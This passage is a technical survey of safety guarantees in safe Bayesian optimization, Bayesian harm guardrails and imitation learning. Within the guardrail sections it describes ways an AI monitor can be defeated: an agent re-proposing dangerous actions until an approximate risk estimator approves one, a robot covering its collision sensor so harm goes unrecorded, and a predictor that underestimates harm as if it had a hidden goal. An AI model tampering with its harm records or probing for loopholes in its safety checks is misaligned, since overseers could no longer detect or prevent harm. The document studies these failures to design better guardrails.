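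Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that, as far as they know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants replaced the proved width with a heuristic, usually a constant β of 2, 3 or 4. Two standard deviations either side of the mean contain 95% of a normal distribution, but with β = 2 that figure applies only to one setting at one time, and to a function drawn at random from the model. For a fixed function of norm 10, the noise-free part of the error alone can require a multiplier of up to 10.

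To measure the consequences, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 functions of norm 10 and ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each, with 20 trials per run. On the worst function, 2,862 of the 10,000 runs with β = 2 tried at least one unsafe setting. None did when SafeOpt used a proved width and the true norm. This version calculates the information gain from the settings tried instead of using the maximum γ. The table gives the results for all 100 functions. Performance is how far the final recommended setting scores above the threshold, as a share of the best possible.

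| Width of the band | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that could not start | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.8% |
| Proved width, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.8% |
| Proved width, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.5% |
| Proved width, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.7% |

These failures came from replacing the proved width with a constant, not from dependence between the data and the algorithm's choices. The replacement breaks the guarantee for independent data too. In a separate experiment, Fiedler and colleagues drew the inputs independently and at random, with 100 inputs in each data set and 10,000 data sets for each of 100 functions. The band with β = 2 still failed to contain the function in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across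 functions. With a spread that large, the band must have failed on most data sets for some functions and on very few for others.

With the proved width and the correct norm, 30% of runs could not start exploring, and these runs were safe only because they never left their first settings. There were also no violations in a million runs, although δ allows them in 1% of runs, which suggests that the band is wider than necessary for these functions.

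### What can replace a known norm

The second row of the table shows what happens when the formula is right but B is too low. Trials cannot establish a safe value for B, because they only determine the smallest norm that fits the results. The true function could have a narrow dip between two tested settings, which would make its norm far larger. The tester who had a clean run but didn't know the mixing time had a similar problem.

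Fiedler and colleagues review the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and find none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into an upper bound. A deliberately high guess is a poor substitute, because an engineer has little basis for saying which guess is high, and doubling B from 10 to 20 more than doubled the share of runs that could not start. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that nobody can currently ensure that an algorithm is safe in practice if its safety depends on this bound.

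Their alternative, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization), takes the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. It uses the Lipschitz constant L, which SafeOpt already needs, and a hard limit E on the size of the noise. After a trial of x_t with result y_t, a setting x at distance d joins the safe set if y_t − E − Ld is at least h. It is then certainly safe, because

f(x) ≥ f(x_t) − Ld ≥ y_t − E − Ld ≥ h

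This guarantee contains no δ and holds regardless of how the algorithm chose its trials. The Gaussian process still guides the search, but β is now an ordinary tuning parameter, and a bad value reduces performance but does not affect safety. In simulations with the same kind of functions, LoSBO had no unsafe runs, failed to start in only 0.018% of runs, and reached 90.9% of the best possible performance. Fiedler and colleagues have no proof that it always explores well, and suspect that it does not in some unusual cases.

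Both of LoSBO's assumptions can be wrong. Normal noise has no hard limit, so even if E is three standard deviations, at least one of 20 readings will be too high by more than E in 2.7% of runs. The engineer also has to know L before the first trial, from physics or a good simulator, because any trials used to estimate it would already have to be safe. The simulations used an L calculated from the true function, plus 10%, so they don't show how LoSBO behaves when L is wrong. Still, a limit on how fast a score changes is easier for an engineer to judge than a norm in an infinite-dimensional space.

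Another group keeps the norm and estimates it from the data. In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) train a neural network to predict the norm from the results so far. The algorithm then generates many random functions that fit the data and, if necessary, raises the prediction until it exceeds their average norm plus a Hoeffding margin. Hoeffding's inequality is valid here because the random functions are drawn independently, but it only applies to the functions that the designers chose to generate. To extend the result to the real f, the method assumes that the random functions have, on average, at least as large a norm as f. Under that assumption, the estimate is high enough with probability 1 − δ. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann leave a proof of safety to future work and acknowledge that the assumption can fail when the true norm is very large, the trials are few and the random functions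 vary too little.

A successor, *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), does prove safety, under a different assumption. It assumes that the norm of f and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. The true norm is then equally likely to have any rank among them, much as in split conformal prediction. With 1,000 random functions, the algorithm can discard the largest norms, a little under 80 of them, and use the next largest as B. For the parameters in the paper's experiments, the theorem gives 99% confidence that all trials in a run are safe with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%.

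In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimated norm was too low for two. The test was favourable because the researchers built these functions in much the same way as the random functions, and drew the inputs at random instead of letting the algorithm choose them. The algorithm also tuned the controller of a real pendulum over 30 iterations without an unsafe trial. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that f is a single fixed function, so their assumption amounts to saying that they can sample from the process that produced it. In effect, this replaces a guess about the norm with a prior distribution over functions.

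In *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) assume nothing about f and adjust the safety margin after each result, but they guarantee only that the share of unsafe trials stays below a chosen nonzero limit. A limit of 5% may be acceptable for film recommendations but not for a robot that breaks when it falls. When the safety readings are noisy, the guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ and requires a known bound on the tail of the noise.

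### A sum that was not a martingale

The noise is a martingale difference because of the order of events, but other errors in the same problem may not be martingale differences. *Gaussian Process Optimization with Mutual Information* (Contal, Perchet and Vayatis, 2013) proposed an algorithm, GP-MI, for finding the maximum of f without a safety constraint. Its regret in round t, r_t = f(x*) − f(x_t), is the score lost by not choosing the best setting x*. According to the paper's theorem, the total regret over T rounds grows only like a power of ln T, whereas the bound for the standard algorithm, GP-UCB, grows roughly like √T.

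They later added an erratum that withdraws the theorem. The proof relied on the sum

M_T = Σ (r_t − E[r_t | y₁, …, y_{t−1}])

The sum is not a martingale with respect to the observations, although the proof treats it as one. Each term has mean zero given the earlier observations, but a martingale's past values must also be determined by those observations. The sum's past values are not, because the algorithm receives only the noisy scores y_t, not the regret.

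Suppose, as an extreme case, that a hidden coin toss makes an error equal to +1 in every round or −1 in every round, and the observations are too noisy to reveal which. Given the observations, each error has mean zero. If the errors were martingale differences, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality would imply that their sum over 100 rounds is below 25 with probability at least 95%, but the sum is 100 with probability one half. The regrets in GP-MI are linked in a similar way because they all depend on the same unknown function f.

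The theorem would hold if the algorithm could observe each regret, because one round would then reveal the coin. Contal and colleagues say so in the erratum, and report finding cases in which GP-MI becomes overconfident and misses the maximum. The error had not shown up in the experiments, where GP-MI's results were "remarkably good".

### Why adaptive choices need a wider band

For normal noise, Takeno, Iwazaki and Takeuchi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for UCB-Style Gaussian Process Bandits via Data Thinning*, set out two widths side by side. With N settings on the list, they are

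inputs chosen from past results: B + √(2γ + 2 ln(1/δ))
inputs chosen without regard to the noise: B + √(2 ln(2N) + 2 ln(1/δ))

The difference comes from the weighted noise, Σ wᵢεᵢ. If the inputs do not depend on the noise, the weights are fixed numbers and the sum is normal, with a standard deviation of at most σ(x). A margin that covers N settings then needs only a term in ln N. If the algorithm chooses inputs from past results, the weights also depend on the noise, just as the number of tosses depended on the first result for the coin that got a second toss only after a success. The width that depends on γ is valid however the noise affected the choices.

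For a list of 4,096 settings, the adaptive width is larger than the other width once γ exceeds 9.0. The comparison is slightly unfair to the adaptive width, which holds after every trial, while the other holds at one time fixed in advance. But γ keeps growing with the number of trials, T. For a common kernel that allows fairly rough functions of three variables, the known bound on γ grows like T^(3/8), ignoring logarithmic factors, so it increases more than fivefold between 100 and 10,000 trials.

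Takeno and colleagues also dispute a 2024 proof by Wang and others of a near-optimal regret bound for ordinary GP-UCB with Gaussian noise. One equation in that proof treats the noise as independent of a quantity that depends on the chosen inputs. The two are dependent because the algorithm chooses later inputs in response to earlier noise. Korda and Prashanth's bound for temporal-difference learning failed at a similar step. Takeno and colleagues think the gap in the GP-UCB proof would be difficult to repair. They cite a 2026 paper by Wang and Zhang which claims that GP-UCB is suboptimal under some conditions, but they do not disprove the 2024 bound themselves.

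Their own remedy is data thinning. After each trial, the computer draws fresh normal noise ξ with the same variance as the measurement noise ε, and stores two versions of the result, y + ξ and y − ξ. Their errors, ε + ξ and ε − ξ, have covariance Var(ε) − Var(ξ) = 0, and are therefore independent because they are jointly normal. The algorithm chooses its inputs using only the first version. The noise in the second version is then independent of all the inputs, so a band built from the second version can use the narrower width.

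Each version has twice the noise variance, which can make σ up to √2 times as large. With 4,096 settings, δ = 0.1, γ = 50 and B = 1, the adaptive band extends 11.2 standard deviations from the mean, and the thinned band extends at most 8.1 of those same standard deviations. With B = 10, the figures are 20.2 and at most 20.9, so thinning may not help when the norm bound is large. The method also requires normal noise with a known variance.

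SafeOpt cannot simply use the narrower band to choose its trials, because the inputs would again depend on the noise in the data used to compute the band. An engineer could instead run SafeOpt with the wider band on the first version of the results, and keep the second version until the end to check the setting SafeOpt recommends.

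## A Bayesian guardrail with and without independent data

SafeOpt can assess an untried setting because it assumes that similar settings have similar scores. A Bayesian guardrail instead starts from a list of theories, each of which assigns a probability to each possible observation and to harm after each possible action. Before the agent acts, the guardrail checks the probability of harm under the plausible theories and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a limit C.

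*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves one bound on harm for i.i.d. data and another that does not require independence. The guardrail considers a set of theories, one of which is right, though nobody knows which. If it follows the majority, it can overrule the right theory. Using the highest risk estimate from any theory ensures that it never underestimates the risk, but it may then forbid almost everything. The two theorems concern which theories the guardrail can ignore.

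Each theory starts with a prior probability, and its posterior after some data is proportional to that prior times the probability the theory assigned to the data. Suppose the delivery robot is considering a shortcut down a wet ramp, and three theories about the ramp began with equal priors.

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted chance of a fall | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the ramp grips well | 0.90 | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
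| B: it is slippery in places | 0.09 | 5% | 0.0045 |
| C: it is slippery throughout | 0.01 | 40% | 0.0040 |

The average prediction, weighted by the posteriors, is 0.94%. If theory C is true, this is far too low.

### The bound for independent data

The rule for i.i.d. data picks the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm, and uses that theory's prediction. For the ramp, it picks B, so the estimate is 5%. The theorem assumes that the data are independent draws from the true theory, that no two theories on the list are the same distribution, and that the true theory has a positive prior. Under these assumptions, there is a number N such that the rule never underestimates the harm after N observations.

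The proof is short. With i.i.d. data, the posterior of the true theory tends to 1, so from some point on it is larger than any other. Let τ* be the true theory, τ′ the one the rule picks, P the posterior and h the predicted harm. From that point on,

P(τ*) · h(τ′) ≥ P(τ′) · h(τ′) ≥ P(τ*) · h(τ*)

The first step holds because τ* has the largest posterior, and the second because τ′ has the largest product. Dividing by P(τ*) gives h(τ′) ≥ h(τ*).

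The theorem does not give the value of N, which depends on the data as well as the theories. If two theories differ only in their predictions for icy ramps, and one trip in 10,000 includes an icy ramp, the data cannot favor the true theory over the other until such a trip occurs. A user cannot tell from the posteriors whether the robot has reached N. If theory C is true, the robot has not reached N, and the real risk is eight times its estimate of 5%.

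### The bound without independence

In the second theorem, each theory gives probabilities for whole sequences, so an observation may depend on everything before it. The posterior of the true theory then need not tend to 1, but it is unlikely to fall far. Let W_t be the inverse of that posterior after t observations. If the next observation is z, Bayes' rule gives

W_{t+1} = Σ_j P_t(j) · p_j(z) / ( P_t(τ*) · p*(z) )

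where P_t(j) is the current posterior of theory j, and p_j(z) and p*(z) are the probabilities of z under theory j and the true theory, given the past. Since z really occurs with probability p*(z), this factor cancels in the expected value:

E[W_{t+1} | past] ≤ (1/P_t(τ*)) · Σ_j P_t(j) · Σ_z p_j(z) = W_t

The last step holds because each theory's probabilities add up to 1, and so do the posteriors. The inverse posterior is therefore a supermartingale.

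For example, suppose a coin is fair, and the prior gives equal probability to the true theory and to the theory that the coin lands heads 90% of the time. W starts at 2. After heads, the posterior of the true theory is 0.36 and W is 2.8. After tails, the posterior is 0.83 and W is 1.2. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the average of W is still 2.

By Ville's inequality, the probability that W ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior.

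The guardrail uses this floor to select theories. It ranks them by posterior and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The combined posterior is at most 1, so the guardrail keeps every theory with a posterior of α or more. If α is below δ times the prior of the true theory, the true theory stays in the set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. While the true theory is in the set, the highest harm prediction in the set is at least the true probability of harm.

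For the ramp, 95% confidence requires α to be below 1/60. With α just under that value, the guardrail drops theory C and estimates the risk at 5%. For 99% confidence, α must be below 1/300, so the guardrail keeps theory C and estimates the risk at 40%. Theory C's posterior is 3% of its prior, and a true theory's posterior falls that far below its prior in at most 3% of runs.

The agent may choose its actions by any rule based on what it has observed. Given the past, every theory assigns the same probability to the agent's choice, so the choice cancels out of Bayes' rule and does not change the posteriors. The result of the action then has the probabilities assumed in calculating W. The argument would fail if the choice depended on the result, for instance if an operator deleted the records of trips that went badly.

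The number of actions the agent proposes does not change δ either. The bound can fail only if the true theory drops out of the set, and the probability of that does not depend on which actions the guardrail checks. The bound also covers the next action of a policy that has just changed, because the theories already contain a prediction for that action. The Azuma–Hoeffding bound covers only the average risk of past policies.

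The limit C applies to each action separately. Over T steps, the chance of any harm is at most δ + TC. With δ = 0.05, T = 25 and C = 0.2%, this bound is 10%.

### The price of a small α

With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. A theory with a posterior probability of one in 20,000 can then block an action on its own.

The lower bound on the true theory's posterior cannot be much higher in general. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which a particular first observation has probability δ under the true theory and probability 1 under its rival, and the two theories agree about everything afterwards. If the true theory's prior is small, this observation cuts its posterior to about δ times the prior, and no later data can restore it because the theories make the same predictions from then on. With i.i.d. data the loss could not be permanent,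 because observations that distinguish the theories would keep arriving.

A small α is less of a drawback when the theories can be distinguished using the data. Suppose a coin always lands heads, and one of the 1,024 theories is that it is fair. Each toss halves the probability of the fair-coin theory relative to that of the true theory, so about 15 tosses are enough to drop it. With a million theories, about 25 tosses would be enough.

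But if a false theory agrees with the true one about everything the robot has seen, and differs only in predicting disaster on a route the robot has never taken, the ratio of their posteriors stays at its initial value. Only a trip on that route could refute the false theory, and the guardrail blocks it. Bengio and colleagues list this over-caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating safe behaviour.

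An earlier algorithm had such a mentor. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) introduced the same set of theories and the same supermartingale proof for an agent that imitates a demonstrator. Each theory is a model of how the demonstrator chooses actions. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it. These minimum probabilities add up to less than 1 when the models disagree, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

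In their toy example, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three demanding clients, who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. There are 531,441 models of the travel agent, and α is 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client ever left. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker. It bounds the expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, and the bound contains the factor α⁻³. If all the models have equal prior probability, the bound here is about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

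So a tiny α does not necessarily stop an agent from acting. When the models disagree, the imitator asks for help and gets data that settle the disagreement. The guardrail only blocks the action, which provides no new information.

### The exploding-bandit experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit with ten arms. Each of ten features is randomly present or absent in each arm, and the agent knows which features each arm has. A hidden list determines which features earn a reward. An arm's average reward is the number of rewarded features it has, and each pull adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible hidden lists is a theory, and all are equally likely at the start.

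The bandit explodes if a reward exceeds a fixed limit. The limit is the expected average reward of the best arm, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. Pulling an arm whose average equals the limit causes an explosion half the time, while pulling one whose average is two points lower causes an explosion 2.3% of the time. The agent favours arms with high expected rewards. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the bandit explodes or the guardrail rejects every arm.

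The experiment ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail with several values of C. Two guardrails used the theorems, a third used the posterior average, and a fourth used the true theory, which would not be available in practice.

| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True theory | Near zero at small C, frequent at C = 0.1 | Generally higher than with the posterior average |
| Posterior average | Zero at small C, frequent at larger C | Generally lower than with the true theory |
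| α near 0 | Few, even at larger C | Low |
| α near 1 | Frequent | Higher, until early deaths reduce it at C = 0.1 |
| Rule for i.i.d. data | Few, as with α near 0 | Low, as with α near 0 |

Even a guardrail that uses the true probability of death allows many deaths at C = 0.1, because the limit applies to each pull separately. An agent that took a 10% risk on each of 25 pulls would die in 93% of episodes.

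With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action. The episodes were too short for it to do much better. If a theory is wrong about one feature, each pull of an arm with that feature makes the theory less likely by a factor of about 1.65 on average, so dropping it at α = 0.00005 takes about 20 such pulls. Only about half the arms have any given feature, so this would take roughly 40 pulls in total, but an episode has at most 25.

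The rule for i.i.d. data was just as cautious, although its assumptions were false. The agent's policy changed as it learned, so the data were not i.i.d., and two different hidden lists can give the same rewards on all ten arms. The rule is cautious because it maximises the product of a theory's posterior and the harm that theory predicts. At the start all posteriors are equal, so it picks the theory that predicts the most harm. Later, a theory that predicts a 50% risk still beats one that predicts 0.1%, unless its posterior is 500 times smaller. No proof guarantees this caution for such data, and the ramp example shows how the rule can pass over a true theory that predicts harm.

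For intermediate values of α, the guardrail performed much like the posterior average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse. The test favoured the posterior average because the researchers drew the hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the guardrail used as its prior. Under that condition, exactly 1% of the actions to which the posterior average assigns a 1% risk explode in the long run. The α-based bound has the advantage of holding for each possible truth separately, including truths that the prior makes unlikely, but this experiment did not test that advantage.

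In another experiment, the agent pulled arms at random with no guardrail and no deaths, and the researchers compared the α-based estimates with the true risks. The theorem guarantees that the true theory stays in the set with probability at least 1 − 1,024α. This lower bound is about 90% for α = 0.0001 and guarantees nothing once α exceeds 0.001. For larger α, the estimate was at or above the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees.

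That success rate is misleading because it came from the safer arms. For arms that actually exploded half the time, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. A developer who relaxed α because most estimates were high enough would be relying on the safer arms, which matter least.

### If the true theory is not on the list

Both theorems require the true theory to have a positive prior. Bengio and colleagues show what can happen otherwise with a fair coin and two wrong theories, for instance one in which it lands heads 70% of the time and one in which it does so 30% of the time. The posterior swings between the two theories forever, and each theory's probability comes arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often.

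No choice of α makes a guardrail safe in this situation. Suppose an action causes harm if the next two tosses differ. The true risk is 50%, but both theories give 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%. A guardrail with a limit of 45% would allow the action even if it kept both theories and used the higher estimate.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that the list could in principle include every computer program that could describe the demonstrator, with a prior that halves for each extra bit of length. But to set α, the user needs a lower bound on the prior of the true theory, and therefore an upper bound on the length of an unknown program. They offer no general way to estimate this prior, and they acknowledge that in many real settings no model on the list will match the demonstrator exactly. Users of SafeOpt face the same difficulty with its norm bound, which they cannot determine from the data.

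The guardrail must also compute the posterior. A computer can update 1,024 theories one by one, but not every program up to a given length. Bengio and colleagues assume exact posteriors in their theorems, but propose training neural networks to approximate them. They note that finding the set of theories selected by α is much harder than approximating the posterior.

Approximation also makes repeated attempts a problem again. With exact posteriors, extra proposals do not add to the chance of error. But suppose a network wrongly approves one dangerous action in 1,000, and its errors are independent. An agent that keeps proposing dangerous actions then has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved within 1,000 attempts. Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that an agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator, but leave this open.

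### Tampering with the record of harm

The guardrail needs data that contain information about harm, but it does not need a written safety rule. Bengio and colleagues leave producing such data to future work, and describe one way the data could go wrong. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the system records harm. While the recording works, they make the same predictions, so the data cannot distinguish between them.

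Suppose the delivery robot considers covering its collision sensor. The recorded-harm theory predicts no recorded collisions afterwards, and so no harm. Under the true-harm theory, tampering is itself harmful, and the risk is, say, 90%. If α is small enough to keep both theories, the guardrail uses the higher figure and blocks the action. A guardrail that used the posterior average might not block it. If the true-harm theory's prior were a hundredth of the other's, the average would be about 0.9%, below a limit of 1%.

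This protection covers only the first act of tampering. Once the sensor is covered, the data follow the recorded-harm theory, and the supermartingale argument no longer protects the true-harm theory. Suppose the robot then makes three trips. On each, the true-harm theory predicts a recorded collision with 99% probability, but the sensor records none. That theory's posterior falls about a millionfold relative to its rival's, and with α = 0.00005 it drops out of the set. The guardrail can then approve harmful actions as long as the harm will not be recorded.

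### LawZero's later design

Bengio now leads research at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is developing a system called Scientist AI. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), Scientist AI would assess the actions of other AI systems and block those that may cause harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the formal argument for the system. The system is a predictor that approximates the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language, and a guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too much.

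This guardrail uses the posterior average instead of the most worrying plausible theory, which avoids the search for that theory and most of the over-caution but loses the earlier guarantee. For the wet ramp, the average is 0.94% even if theory C is true and the real risk is 40%. The lower bound on the true theory's posterior still gives a weak guarantee that the true risk is at most the average divided by the product of δ and that theory's prior. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 0.05, the average would have to be below 0.0005% to certify a true risk below 10%.

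The 2026 paper therefore defines safety relative to the posterior, and leaves open whether the data contain enough information to identify the relevant hazards. It still assumes that the list contains a correct model. Its main theorem shows that the probability of training producing a predictor that systematically underestimates harm, as if it had a hidden goal, is at most R × K. R is the largest share of such dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar training loss, and K is the largest factor by which training can increase that share.

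Nobody can compute R or K directly. The argument that R is small assumes that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. The paper considers a chatbot whose guardrail must misjudge 100 turns with each of 100 users. If each error had probability 1% and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper warns that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. Errors in one predictor can have a common cause. If one predictor in 1,000 had a blind spot that produced all 10,000 errors, the probability would be one in 1,000. Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous predictors among many separately trained ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

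## Imitation learners that leave the states they were tested on

An imitation learner copies an expert, such as a human driver, from recorded demonstrations. The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which trains a model to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. To test the model, one can hold back some demonstrations, draw one state at random from each, and count how often the model disagrees with the expert. These draws are independent, so Hoeffding's bound gives a valid certificate for the learner's error rate ε.

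The certificate covers the states the expert visits. Once the learner is in control, its mistakes can take it to states the expert never visited. This is a policy-induced shift, a change in the data caused by a change of policy. Testing on more demonstrations does not reduce this shift.

### The εT² bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the length of a run. Suppose a run has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and ε is the learner's average error over the steps of the expert's runs. Until its first mistake, the learner meets the same states as the expert. Its chance of making a mistake somewhere in the run is therefore at most the sum of its chances at the T steps, which is Tε. After a mistake, the test says nothing about its behaviour, so it may pay the full cost at all T steps. The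 extra cost compared with the expert is then at most

Tε × T = εT²

A delivery robot can reach this limit. Suppose its route takes 100 steps and starts at a junction where the human driver always turns left. The robot turns right there but copies the driver perfectly on the rest of the route. The junction is one state in 100, so ε is 0.01. In use, the robot takes the wrong corridor on every run. If it never finds its way back, its total loss is 100, which is the largest possible and equals εT². If mistakes did not compound, a 1% error rate would give a loss of 1 per run.

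Errors spread evenly along the route also compound. If the robot has a 1% chance of leaving the route for good at each step, it spends 37 of the 100 steps off the route on average. Doubling the length of a run from 10 steps to 20 raises the average number of steps off the route from 0.53 to 1.97, nearly four times as many.

A learner that can recover from mistakes does better. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) prove in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that its extra cost over the expert's is at most uεT. Here ε is now the error on the states that the learner itself visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Their proof compares runs in which the learner controls the first t steps and the expert controls the rest. Giving the learner one more step changes the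 cost only if it disagrees with the expert at that step, and then adds at most u. Extending the learner's control from no steps to all T therefore adds at most uεT. With ε = 0.01, T = 100 and u = 3, the extra cost is at most 3. If the expert can't undo a mistake, such as a wrong turn that sends the robot down a staircase, u can be as large as T, and the limit is εT² again.

### DAgger

This better bound requires the learner to have a low error on the states its own policy visits. Ross and colleagues propose DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm that collects the data needed for this.

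1. The expert drives, and the algorithm trains a first learner on the recorded states and actions.
2. The learner drives. For each state it meets, the expert supplies the action the expert would have taken there.
3. The algorithm adds these labelled states to all the earlier data and trains a new learner on the whole set.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for N rounds and returns the learner that does best in validation.

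In one version, the expert also takes over for some randomly chosen steps in the early rounds. This keeps a bad first learner from filling the data with states that later learners will never visit.

The guarantee comes from online learning, in which an algorithm commits to a policy in each round before it sees that round's losses. For DAgger, the loss ℓᵢ(π) is the average disagreement between policy π and the expert on the states that round i's learner, πᵢ, visits. A no-regret algorithm ensures that

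(1/N) · Σ ℓᵢ(πᵢ) ≤ ε_N + γ_N

where ε_N is the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight, and the regret γ_N goes to zero as N grows. Retraining on all the data so far has this property if the loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere around a single minimum. A linear controller can meet this condition, but a neural network generally does not.

Each term ℓᵢ(πᵢ) is a learner's loss on the states it visits, so the inequality accounts for the change of policy. At least one of the N learners must have a loss no higher than their average. The guarantee therefore holds for the best learner in the sequence, or for one picked at random before each run. It need not hold for the last learner, just as a bound on a bandit's average risk need not hold for its latest policy.

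The expert must know the right action in every state the learner reaches, including states the expert would never enter. The policy class must also contain a policy that can copy those actions, or ε_N stays large no matter how many rounds are run.

With a finite number of runs, each run's sampling error has mean zero given the earlier rounds, so the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality applies. For N rounds of m runs each and losses between 0 and 1, it adds √(2 ln(1/δ)/(mN)) to the bound. Reducing this term to 0.01 at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) takes about 60,000 runs in total, or 15,000 with the sharper form of the inequality.

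After training, the developer can certify the chosen learner without an expert. If the developer freezes the learner and it completes 299 new independent runs without a failure, the zero-failure rule limits its failure rate to 1% per run. These runs come from the policy being certified. But any failure during them has real consequences, as it does when DAgger lets a half-trained learner drive.

### Driving and game experiments

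Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track floating in space that the kart can fall off. A human supplied the steering labels, and a linear controller steered from a shrunken image of the screen. Each of 20 rounds added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled states. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and contained few examples of recovery. With SMILe, an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell that gradually mixes new policies into the expert's, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

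For 20 laps, the Azuma–Hoeffding term is 0.55, so the theorem could not have certified this result. The evidence for the final controller is its record on the track.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's full internal state, while the learner saw only features of the screen. Stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. DAgger collected 5,000 new labelled states per round, and after 20 rounds its learner travelled an average of 2,980 units per stage. The average was 3,030 if the expert's share of control started at 100% and halved each round. Behaviour cloning again stopped improving. Its Mario often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and so never showed how to get free.

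Errors compounded less in a handwriting task, where the learner reads a word letter by letter and uses its guess for each letter as a clue to the next. A wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input. Accuracy was 82% without the clue, 83.6% when training always supplied the correct previous letter, and 85.5% with DAgger.

### Counting runs instead of steps

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, dispute the view that behaviour cloning needs many more demonstrations for long runs. A simple case shows how this can be. Suppose the expert follows one of M deterministic policies, and the learner picks a policy from this list that matches all n demonstrations at every step. A policy that departs from the expert somewhere in a share ρ of runs would match them all with probability (1 − ρ)^n. If the error probability δ has to cover all M policies, the zero-failure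 rule gives

ρ ≤ ln(M/δ)/n

With a million policies and δ = 0.05, about 1,700 demonstrations are enough to limit ρ to 1%, whether a run has 10 steps or 10,000. The learner and the expert are in the same states until the learner first departs from the expert's actions, so it does so in a share ρ of its own runs too. Its extra cost is therefore at most Tρ.

This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, because their ε is the share of steps on which the learner errs. Errors in 1% of steps can mean an error in every run, as they do for the robot at the junction. A tester who counted runs would find that this robot disagrees with the driver in every held-out demonstration. If a learner instead agrees with a deterministic expert at every step of 299 held-out demonstrations, the tester can certify at 95% confidence that it will depart from the expert in at most 1% of its own runs, even though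 the demonstrations were generated by the expert's policy.

Foster and colleagues prove a more general result for learners that may act at random. Training minimises the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the expert's action. With confidence 1 − δ, the learner's expected total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

8R · ln(2M/δ)/n

where R is the largest possible total reward. If a safe run earns 1 and any other run earns 0, R is 1. About 14,000 demonstrations then bring the learner's failure rate to within one percentage point of the expert's, for runs of any length. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals T, and the shortfall grows in proportion to T instead of T².

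The result requires the expert's policy to be on the learner's list. If the best policy on that list disagrees with the expert in a small share of steps, Foster and colleagues' bound for ordinary behaviour cloning multiplies that share by RT, which brings back the T² growth. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) points out that perfect imitation is often impossible, for instance because a self-driving car perceives the road differently from a human driver. The linear kart controller probably could not match its human expert either.

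The learner must also use the same parameters throughout a run. If it has a separate policy for each step, ln M grows in proportion to T and the growth is again of order T², though DAgger can help in that case. With shared parameters and a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues prove that no interactive method improves on growth of order T/n in the worst case, even when u is 1. An expert who acts at random is harder to copy, and the number of demonstrations may have to grow like T² even if the learner can query the expert.

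The experiments gave the learner the same network architecture as the expert, so a perfect copy was possible. In a simulated walking task and the Atari game BeamRider, with rewards scaled to the length of the run, longer runs did not noticeably increase the learner's shortfall. The shortfall did increase with length in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences require a more complex expert.

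### Exponential growth with continuous actions

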